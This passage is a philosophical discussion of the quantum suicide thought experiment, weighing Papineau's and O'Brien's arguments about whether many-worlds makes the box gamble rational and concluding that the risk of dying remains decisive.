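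Papineau, in *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat*, says that whether you should get in the box depends on which outcomes you count. Suppose coming out unharmed is worth 0, dying is worth −1,000, and staying out is worth −10 because of the possible punishment. If you count only the branches in which you have a living successor, getting in is worth 0, so you should get in. If you count all the branches, getting in is worth −500, so you should refuse, just as you would if only one outcome occurred.

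He considers three reasons for ignoring the fatal branches and rejects them all. One is that only experiences matter, so a future without any has no value. But a person can care whether her secret garden flourishes after her death, and a future with no experiences is still worse for her than one with good experiences. This reason would also imply that death is harmless if there were only one world.

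Another view is that she has a 100 per cent chance of surviving, if we leave out the branches in which she dies. Papineau replies that this figure is right for the survivor afterwards, but that she should use 50 per cent before she gets into the box. *Is Quantum Suicide Painless?* (2004) agrees that someone who accepts many-worlds can still match her credences to the chances.

The last reason is that a branch might exist only if it contains a mind to experience it. Papineau grants that this would make the box safe, but most versions of the theory don't require it. This idea would also imply that an action that would probably destroy all conscious life is not dangerous.

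In *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, O'Brien (2025) thinks these replies establish less than Papineau supposes. He distinguishes "What should I expect to happen?" from "In which future should I expect to find myself?" The second question concerns only futures that contain a successor, so he thinks it is legitimate to ignore the others. Similarly, if you ask what sort of home you could provide if you had a child, your income in futures without a child is irrelevant. He adds that if all outcomes occur, nothing in physics shows that a person who cares only about her surviving successors is irrational. Anyone who thinks she is irrational must accept that there are facts about what people ought to value, which many supporters of many-worlds would rather not do.

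The comparison with the child seems to count against the gamble. Knowing what home you could give a child doesn't tell you whether to have one. Similarly, someone who knows that all her surviving successors will be unharmed doesn't yet know whether to get in the box, because getting in reduces the total weight of the branches in which she has any successors. O'Brien is right that physics gives her no reason to care about this. But most people in a single world would care about dying, even though physics gives them no reason to care about that either.

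O'Brien also tells a story in which physicists discover that the world's fusion reactors should have triggered a fatal decay of empty space every few minutes for twenty years. People gradually accept that many-worlds is true and that they are alive only because some branch always escapes. He expects they would stop being afraid, and suggests that the attitude people could live with is the better one to adopt. They probably would get used to it, but getting used to a danger doesn't make it safe, as with living beside a volcano.

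### Whether surviving would confirm many-worlds

Someone can refuse to gamble and still think that a survivor has learned something. O'Brien reports that Papineau also denies that the survivor learns anything. Like Hacking and White on the survival of this Earth, Papineau holds that the existence of other worlds makes it no more likely that a particular person survives. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, rather than the 1,024 that follows from Tegmark's argument. O'Brien objects that this assumes a deep fact about which successor is really her, when many defenders of the theory hold that there is only psychological continuity. If the only successor is the survivor, she learns nothing by discovering that she is the survivor.

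Tegmark's position is hard to accept because it implies that the experimenter and her assistant should disagree enormously about physics even after telling each other everything they observed. In the branch where she has heard ten clicks, the assistant has watched her survive. On many-worlds, that branch has a weight of 1/1,024, which is exactly her chance of surviving if only one outcome occurs, so the assistant has no new evidence for either theory.

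The argument depends on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which is disputed. *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat* (Papineau, 2004) argues that many-worlds accounts for probability better than orthodox views do. *Against Many Worlds* (Adlam and Barandes, 2026) argues that no version of many-worlds can account for the Born rule, from which quantum mechanics gets its successful predictions.

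The formula for flawed arguments applies to anyone tempted by the gamble. Suppose her credence in many-worlds is 0.95, and her credence that only the surviving branches matter, if many-worlds is true, is 0.9. Even with this much confidence in her physics and philosophy, there is about a one in seven chance that the argument for her safety is wrong, in which case ten pulls of the trigger will almost certainly kill her. Her family would lose her in nearly every branch even if the argument were sound.
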